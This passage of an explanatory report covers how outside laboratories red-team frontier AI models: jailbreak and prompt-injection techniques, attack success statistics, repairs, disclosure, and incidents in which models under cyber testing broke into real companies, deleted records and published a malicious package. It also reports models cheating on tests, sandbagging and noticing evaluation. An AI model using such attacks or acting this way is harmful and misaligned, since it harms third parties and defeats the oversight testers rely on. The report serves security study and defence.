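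Signatories must give these outsiders "adequate" access, including, "as appropriate", access to the model's internals, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The outsiders should also get relevant information, such as the model's standing instructions and past test results, along with engineering help and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, about four times as long as the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. The developer may not store or analyse the testers' prompts or the model's answers without the testers' permission.

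Words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" leave developers a lot of discretion. Charnock and colleagues think the Code's wording implies a scale on which black-box access would count as current best practice and grey-box access as the state of the art, but their interpretation isn't binding. The Code is firmer about access after release, when signatories must give a sufficient number of outside evaluators free access to the strongest version on sale and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also may not retaliate against testers who follow the rules.

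### From threat model to severity rating

A test begins with a threat model, which describes the attacker that the safeguards are supposed to stop, including what they want, which parts of the system they can reach, and how much skill, time and money they have. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), testers should at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. Its glossary defines one attacker as a group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. That definition is for protecting the model against theft, but it is a useful comparison. A handful of testers with a week of access are much weaker, so their failure to break a model shows little about what such a group could do.

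Attackers who use prompt injection also tend to want secrecy. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes Gray Swan's public contest, in which competitors had to hijack an agent without its user noticing. An attack that makes an agent send off a file is much less dangerous if the agent then tells the user.

The laboratory next chooses what it will try to make the model do. In a jailbreak test, this means answering specific harmful requests, preferably ones where an expert can judge whether the answer would help someone cause harm. In a test of an agent, it means taking a particular action, such as forwarding a document or running a program. The laboratory also decides whether to attack the model alone, the model with its classifiers, or the whole product. CAISI attacked the whole product when it tested ChatGPT Agent. It used its early access mainly to learn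 how the system was built, then attacked the released version.

Testers usually start by hand to learn how the model responds. Well-known attacks include giving the model a role to play, disguising a request's purpose, splitting the request into harmless-looking parts, rephrasing it after a refusal, and escalating gradually over a conversation. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, has warned that attackers now also use long passages resembling computer code, which models treat as genuine instructions.

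Testing a model with conversations can give very different results from testing it with single messages. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that researchers at Cisco, the networking company, attacked 15 models from five developers with both single messages and conversations. (Despite the title, most of what the article describes is jailbreaking.) Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded with 2.7% of single messages but 24.7% of conversations. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 18.1% and 73.3%. Three Amazon models, however, resisted conversations better than single messages. So a laboratory that tests only single messages can't reliably predict how well a model will resist attacks in conversation, or even how models will rank.

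Once the testers know roughly what works, they automate it. In July 2026 FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and wrote software to combine them, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, the random search found 63 universal jailbreaks (about 6% of attempts) and the expert-guided search found 385 (77%). Human judgement still helped a great deal, but the software could break Grok without it, and a universal jailbreak for Grok cost about $58 to find. UK AISI has gone further with an automated technique called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which it says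 generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The testers then repeat a successful attack many times, with small changes, in case the first success was a fluke. They also need to read the model's responses, because an automatic grader may count an attack as successful when the model appears to comply but gives vague or wrong instructions. Finally, somebody should try the attack on the version the public will get. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent Anthropic summaries of their early findings so that the company could try to reproduce them on the test snapshots and the final model.

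The last step is to rate severity. A jailbreak is worse if it works across many requests, if an amateur could use it, if the answers would be hard to find elsewhere, and if it took little effort to discover. UK AISI measures that effort by the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one model generation and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. The laboratory doesn't always assign the ratings itself. At Google DeepMind, outside testers handed over their data and the company's own experts rated the severity.

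### What an attack success rate means

Laboratories report most results as an attack success rate, which means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the attacker had. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that 15 attempts all fail is 0.98^15, or about 74%, so the attacker has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 attempts, that chance rises to about 87%.

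Real attempts aren't independent, so measured success rates can differ greatly from the formula's. In November 2025 Gray Swan's benchmark measured how often prompt injections succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The measured rates below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the last column shows what the formula gives from the one-attempt rate.

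| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

This is probably because some situations are easy to attack and others very hard. The attacker succeeds in the easy ones within the first few attempts and wastes most of the rest on situations where the model resists attack. The formula then overestimates the risk. It can also underestimate the risk, because a skilled person learns from each failure and improves the next attempt, which replaying a fixed list of attacks doesn't capture.

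If a laboratory makes 300 attempts and all of them fail, the attack could still have a success rate of about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the laboratory can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. An attacker who made another 300 attempts at a 1% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. By what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the true rate after n failures and no successes is roughly 3/n. To lower that bound to one in 10,000, the laboratory would need about 30,000 attempts without a success, which is impractical by hand and difficult on a shared connection with a cap.

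In an Anthropic test of its newer Claude Opus 5 as a web-browsing agent, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios once the company's extra safeguards were on, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). That is a good result, but by the rule of three it is compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of such scenarios. FAR.AI likewise found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,500 attacks on each. It sensibly reported this as a lower bound, estimating that finding one would cost more than $14,200. Even that bound may be slightly too high. If $14,200 is what the failed search cost, the same rule allows an average cost of about a third as much.

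The rule also covers only attacks of the kind the laboratory tried. FAR.AI used a basic set of published techniques, so a result of "none found" is least reassuring about a patient attacker with a new method. About seven weeks before FAR.AI announced its result, the US government had suspended access to Fable 5 because another company had found a jailbreak. Anthropic may have fixed that weakness since, and the jailbreak may not have been universal by FAR.AI's definition.

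The arithmetic applies only if the attacker can keep trying, and a developer can watch for repeated attempts and restrict the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 15 attempts has about a three in four chance of succeeding at least once. But OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so an attacker might not get 15 attempts. Such limits help much less against prompt injection, because the attacker has no account to suspend and can leave the same text on a page that thousands of agents will read.

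### Gray Swan's December 2026 figures

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers compromising them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, was the most vulnerable at 94.3%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, also downloadable, was compromised 64.7% of the time, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

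The clearest account of how Gray Swan tests this dates from August, when its benchmark consisted of 1,130 distinct attacks across 28 scenarios. The agent wrote code in some scenarios and called outside tools or operated a computer screen in others. In that version, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the December version is of similar size, the gap between 2.3% and 2.5% is far too small to rank the two Gemini models. Sampling error cannot explain the gap between either of them and 94.3%.

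Gray Swan had a large collection of attacks to learn from. In its contest, whose results came out in March, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. The paper on the contest, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, CAISI and UK AISI, so the attacks are unlikely to be naive. It also means that several developers helped design a contest that tested their own models.

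Even the best scores leave attacks profitable for criminals. At 0.2% per attempt, a malicious line that 10,000 agents read would hijack about 20 of them. The published accounts don't mention any filters that a company adds around its model, so the figures appear to be for models without them, and a well-built product could do better.

### A capability test: UK AISI's Zero Energy

UK AISI tests models' hacking capabilities mainly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks like Zero Energy. Its earlier range, The Last Ones, contained a planned 32-step route from first entry to full control. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

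Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. UK AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network belonged to a fictional company with separate zones for office work, administration and research. It had many of the defences a careful company would install, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and software that monitors each computer for intruders. Each model started on a machine that was connected to the network and loaded with standard hacking tools, but the model had no password for anything on the network. It had to obtain the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research zone, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. The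 testers gave no further guidance.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with one other cut short by an unrelated fault. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. UK AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. By the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as a little under 80%, which would still be worrying.

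The most important flaw in the set-up was a mistake in the network's router. It let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the ones that faced the outside world. UK AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise". The result therefore shows what the models can do once they have a foothold, but not how well they would get one. The institute plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

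The network was also easier to attack than a real one in some ways. No human defenders were watching it, the testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided.

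The test may also understate the models' abilities. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could all have improved the results. Earlier in 2026, the institute found that raising the limit on an agent's computing use changes both its measured ability and how fast the field appears to be moving. A laboratory that stops a run early to save money may therefore record a failure where a more patient attacker would have succeeded.

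### Tests that wear out, and models that notice them

Zero Energy was solved the first time UK AISI used it, and easier tests have become saturated faster. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too highly for it to show which is better. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public hacking benchmark. High scores may also mean that developers have trained on the questions, as Amin Karbasi of Cisco suspects.

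A laboratory can make a test harder by having the model attack real software through flaws that nobody has published, known as zero-days, which it can't have read about in training. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp to build such a benchmark. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that a single zero-day costs $50,000 to $100,000 and that other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. A benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each flaw would lose its value once the software's maker fixed it. One developer suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. Few laboratories will want to try that after a summer in which models under test broke into real companies.

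Irregular has a cheaper approach, in which the model looks for flaws in real software and hardware where nobody has planted any. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in this suite, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of those levels. Neither model solved any in the top category, so the suite isn't saturated yet. A failure is hard to interpret, because the model may have missed a flaw or there may have been none within reach. Irregular sometimes avoids this problem by setting tasks it knows to be impossible and scoring the model on the methods it tries, but those scores are more subjective.

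Models increasingly behave in ways that make testing harder. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests in July 2026. If an agent finds the answer key, for example, its score overstates its skill unless someone reads the record of what it did. Models also increasingly recognise that they are being tested. In one UK AISI experiment, a sandboxed agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the research, despite precautions against this.

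In capability tests, the worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. The EU Code counts this as deception and commits signatories to minimising it. In a search for vulnerabilities, a model that suspects a test could make its safeguards look stronger or weaker than they are. It might refuse more firmly than it would with a real criminal, or it might comply because it has concluded that nobody will get hurt. Testers can look for signs of this in the chain of thought, but only if the developer has shared it and the model writes its suspicions down.

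## How does a finding become a fix?

When a laboratory reports a successful attack, the developer's engineers first try to reproduce it. If they succeed, they decide how serious the attack is and change something to stop it. Ideally, the laboratory then attacks again, and the developer checks that the change hasn't reopened an old weakness or made the model refuse harmless requests. Software companies have handled security flaws in roughly this way for decades, but repairing a model is harder than patching a program.

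The repair that followed the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is unusually well documented in public, although the finding came after release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had used a jailbreak to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, so Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted its export controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

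### Reproducing and rating a finding

A single bad answer may be a fluke, so OpenAI asked the outside testers of GPT-6 Astra for attack trajectories, the full records of messages and actions that led to successful attacks. With these records, its engineers could replay the attacks.

The engineers also need to know whether a jailbroken model is still capable, since some jailbreaks garble the request so badly that the answers are useless. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company checked this for the best universal jailbreak that its own automated search had found. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After further repairs it succeeded on none,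 although that result covers only this one attack.

Software companies rate flaws on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent. Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, after Fable 5 returned. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score is based on much the same factors as a tester's own rating: what the jailbreak adds to existing tools, its breadth, its ease of use and how easily a criminal could learn of it. Raters may raise the resulting level but not lower it.

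If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the rating is zero whatever the other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon finding would probably score zero or close to it under this rule. The rule is sensible, but it suits a developer that had just made the same argument about its own product. It also means that a jailbreak can become less severe without anyone fixing it, because other companies' models have caught up.

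Laboratories have little say in severity ratings. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many developers, and Gleave, who runs it, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own repair timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

### Why a developer can't simply patch a model

A jailbreak can't be traced to particular lines of code and fixed there, as a software bug usually can. It works because of billions of numbers that the model acquired in training, and an attacker can word the same request in endless ways. The developer can retrain the model, add or improve a classifier, change the product around the model, or watch users more closely. Most serious repairs combine several of these.

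Retraining can work very well, but it is slow and its effects are hard to predict. OpenAI tested three models on the same set of jailbreaks, which asked for high-risk help with biology. GPT-5.5 resisted 11.5% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.8%, and GPT-6 Astra 97.3%. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had concentrated on the surrounding classifiers, so Sol's low score doesn't mean that most of these attacks would have worked on the public product, but it does show that a newer model can be easier to jailbreak than an older one. OpenAI then worked harder on the model itself for Astra. Davies, whose team tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, found in *State of Jailbreaks* that a model's general ability explains only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvement to engineering effort.

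A classifier is quicker to change because it is separate from the model, as Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 illustrates, but it may miss an attack that doesn't resemble its training examples. Changing the product can close one route completely, for example by stopping an agent from opening certain files or by making it ask the user before sending anything, but the model would still follow the same injected instruction if it arrived by another route. Closer monitoring helps the developer suspend persistent attackers, but it is little use against someone who already has a working jailbreak and needs only one answer.

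OpenAI has said that prompt injection, like scams on the web, will probably never be fully solved, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*.

Nearly every repair that blocks more attacks also risks blocking more honest users. SecureBio measured both effects on Astra, using biology requests that it had sorted into harmful and harmless:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
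|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra let through about half as many harmful requests but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. Out of a million harmless requests like those in the test, it would refuse about 47,000 instead of 10,000.

Developers sometimes deliberately block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic sets its classifiers to do this, calls it a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It sends blocked requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, so that the user still gets an answer. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models, and users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. A retest needs to include harmless requests as well as jailbreaks, because a model that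 refused everything would stop every jailbreak. OpenAI warns that some of the high safety scores of GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest new model, may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

Developers also need to check that old attacks haven't started working again. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and found no material loss of protection. It then tried systematic variations on known attacks, and none produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. OpenAI also searched for new techniques, found jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and added protections against them.

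### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 led to a very fast repair. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) explains that CAISI's testers found two previously unknown vulnerabilities of the traditional software kind. The testers first thought them useless to an attacker, because other security measures in the product stood in the way. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this mistake to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI.)

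The testers then combined the two flaws with an agent-hijacking attack, which got them past the AI-based protections. The chain worked about half the time and would have let an attacker take over the user's session. The CAISI team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the flaws, and it included specialists in both cybersecurity and AI agents. A team with only one of those skills might have missed the attack, because conventional security testers might have dismissed the two flaws as unexploitable, and people who only write jailbreaks might never have found them.

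CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI stopped it from working within one business day. OpenAI didn't explain which step of the attack it had blocked. One day is enough to fix ordinary software but hardly enough to retrain a model, so OpenAI probably repaired the two software flaws or the product around them and left much of the agent's susceptibility to hijacking in place.

CAISI did its preparatory study of the product before release, but the attack and the repair came afterwards. OpenAI hasn't published how long users were exposed, and it doesn't mention a retest by CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work led to security improvements but refers readers to the companies for the details.

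### UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse lasted much longer and included repeated retesting. It began in May 2025, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and three months before it released GPT-5, and continued through both launches. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only versions of its models and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the safety monitors, the models that check conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI switched off some protections, including account bans, so that the testers could attack one part of the system at a time.

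The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up particular results. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by correcting how its systems enforced its policies or by training its classifiers further.

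UK AISI discovered configuration errors that let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. These were among the most useful findings, and they didn't depend on clever wording. A laboratory that tested only the model would have missed them, and a better classifier may not help if the material never reaches it. OpenAI also used UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitors and measure the improvement. This is a reasonable way to repair known weaknesses, though the monitors may still miss new attacks.

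Sixteen researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety also tested ChatGPT Agent before its launch. They submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI's engineers used the findings to make repairs before release.

By the end of the most intensive period, UK AISI could still find universal attacks on the full system. But these attacks required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers were developing them, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. UK AISI's own statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms that it had deep access, including to non-public tools, but doesn't rate the result.

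### Anthropic's classifiers

CAISI and UK AISI also tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude models for jailbreaks. The testing covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and continued afterwards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the testers' access. They had versions of the models with protection ranging from none to full, so they could write an attack against an unprotected model and then adapt it to get past one defence after another. They also saw the classifiers' scores, the design of the safeguards and a list of weaknesses that Anthropic already knew about. The teams communicated daily at the busiest times.

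Anthropic's repairs varied in depth. It patched its classifiers against false claims of human review, and it improved its filters after testers split harmful text into innocent-looking pieces and scattered them through a longer passage. A more sophisticated universal jailbreak encoded the whole harmful exchange to evade the usual detection. Anthropic decided that blocking this one method wouldn't be enough, so it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

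The testers also built software that automatically improved attacks and turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its safeguards when it published its account in September 2025. The company claims its improved systems can recognise disguised harmful content "regardless of encoding method". That seems too strong, since an attacker can always invent another code. Anthropic published no success rates from before and after the repairs and didn't separate findings made before release from later ones.

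### What a private laboratory can copy

A private laboratory can test in repeated rounds, as the institutes did, if the developer allows it, and by 2026 OpenAI was allowing this. Four private organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on 3 June, five weeks before its release. They already knew OpenAI's policies from testing its earlier models. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' decisions as they happened. OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before launch.

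Laboratories outside government can't copy the institutes' links to the rest of government or their knowledge of national security threats, which both Anthropic and Microsoft value. Government testers also carry more weight. CAISI's opinion of the repaired Fable 5 mattered partly because it belongs to the government that had imposed the export controls. Gleave's complaints show that FAR.AI can't make a developer accept its view of a finding.

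UK AISI's results on GPT-5.6 were less reassuring than those of the private organisations. It found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours, and some worked for long tasks such as developing an exploit. It expected further testing to find similar ones even after OpenAI had dealt with those it reported. Four private organisations found no jailbreak for GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own testers, who could read the model's chain of thought, found some that got the model to help with exploits, though these may not have met the same criteria. A developer should therefore be cautious about treating a clean result from private testers as proof that its fixes have worked.

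### Coordinated disclosure for AI

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker first and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it, often about 90 days. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is harder to apply to AI models. A fix may be only partial, so it's unclear when publishing becomes safe. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so telling only one company can leave the others exposed.

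In *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI. They came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, the bug-reporting company HackerOne and UL's nonprofit research arm. Longpre and Appel summarise the paper's proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

Researchers would fill in a standard flaw report that identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, lists the policies the flaw violates, and includes tags to help the developer set priorities. For a flaw in a model's answers, the report should also include statistics on how often the bad answer appears, so that the developer doesn't spend time on a one-off result.

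The paper also includes legal wording for a safe harbour, which is a developer's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its published rules. Without one, many researchers can't be sure they are allowed to look for flaws, because a company's terms of service may prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection. Gleave adds that existing protections may not clearly cover jailbreaks, since companies often exclude them from their ordinary security reporting channels. The paper recommends that developers pay bounties for a wide range of flaws, including safety problems that ordinary bug bounties leave out.

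These protections matter less to a laboratory that the developer has hired, because it already has permission to attack the model. Its contract may, however, limit whom it can tell about its findings. Longpre and Appel call such contracted work "second-party" testing and reserve "third-party" for researchers with no contract.

For flaws shared by several developers, the paper proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would receive reports and pass them to every affected party, including model developers, the companies that build products on their models, and government agencies. It would set a date for telling the public and handle requests for more time. A laboratory that found a jailbreak in one client's model could then warn the client's competitors through the centre instead of contacting each one. The centre would also hold working attacks on many unrepaired products, which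 thieves would want badly, so it would need very good security.

Developers have since adopted parts of this. Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and planned a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI has a 24-hour rapid-response programme. Anthropic is drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system. A shared scale would help companies pass findings to each other, but it wouldn't oblige them to.

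### What developers rarely publish

Developers seldom publish enough to show how well they repair what testers find. OpenAI says it fixed "all findings" from the private testers of GPT-5.6 but doesn't say how many there were, how serious they were or how long each repair took. It also tracked the repair of each finding for Astra but published no totals. Published repair times, such as the one day for ChatGPT Agent, are therefore rare, and companies have an obvious reason to publicise their fastest repairs. Publishing the number of findings at each severity level and the typical repair time would give attackers very little help.

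Outside checks are also patchy. After UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times. A configuration problem prevented UK AISI from confirming that the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder places the problem in the version that OpenAI deployed, so the public was using safeguards whose final update UK AISI had been unable to verify.

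OpenAI says that it "mitigated" all the private testers' findings on GPT-5.6 before launch, but that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks from UK AISI. The second wording leaves open whether those fixes succeeded.

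## How can a test itself do damage?

To test hacking ability, a laboratory has a model attempt attacks, often with the model's safeguards turned off, and relies on a sandbox to keep those attacks from affecting anyone else. If one network setting is wrong, the model can reach computers all over the world, whose owners never agreed to take part in the test and may not notice that they are involved.

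Cyber tests also encourage the behaviour most likely to cause an accident. They favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, as Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testing a new model usually takes at least thousands of simulations, with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The firm found that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations led to an incident. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 simulations has about a 39% chance of producing at least one incident (1 − 0.9999^5,000).

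Cutting the internet connection is the obvious precaution, but it makes the test less realistic. Real attackers download tools and look things up, so a model tested offline may seem less dangerous than it is. Testers therefore sometimes leave the connection on.

### The Irregular incidents

By late July 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had reached the open internet during Irregular's tests and broken into real organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access, but the connection was open.

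The companies explain the open connection differently. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding with Irregular. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (CNN, quoted in Willison, 2026). A source told Axios that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the tests had run without the right isolation settings and mentioned time pressure (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026).

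A second mistake gave some of the models a real target. One scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company, but when they checked it, they missed a real website with the same name. Irregular says its instructions included the internal addresses where the model should look, and the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation. In a handful of runs, models from several developers targeted the real site, which had poor security. One model also reached a site with a similar name and found login details that someone had posted publicly.

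Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of such damage. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

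Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic counts this as one affected organisation, although the package also ran on 14 other systems.

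In the third incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company. Altogether, six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500, led to a break-in.

Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. Anthropic began looking for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, found the three incidents by the next day, and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July, according to OpenAI (2026). Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) reports that Meta also learned of its case from Irregular.

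Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, after failing to find a way to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

| Developer | When the test ran | What its models broke into | When the public learned |
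|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (early Opus 4.6) | January | Third-party systems | September |
| Anthropic (three other models) | April onwards | Three organisations | 30 July |
| Google | May | Three companies | 18 September |
| Meta | Early July | One company | 5 August |
| OpenAI | Not stated | One website | 4 August |

These figures can't simply be added up to give a number of victims, because models from several developers attacked the same website.

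In Meta's case, the then-unreleased model Muse Spark 1.1 got into a website's database and changed it, and Meta's security team went through more than 10,000 records of the model's activity, according to EconoTimes. Google's Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used publicly posted login details in two others. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified the companies as real.

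### What Irregular wouldn't say

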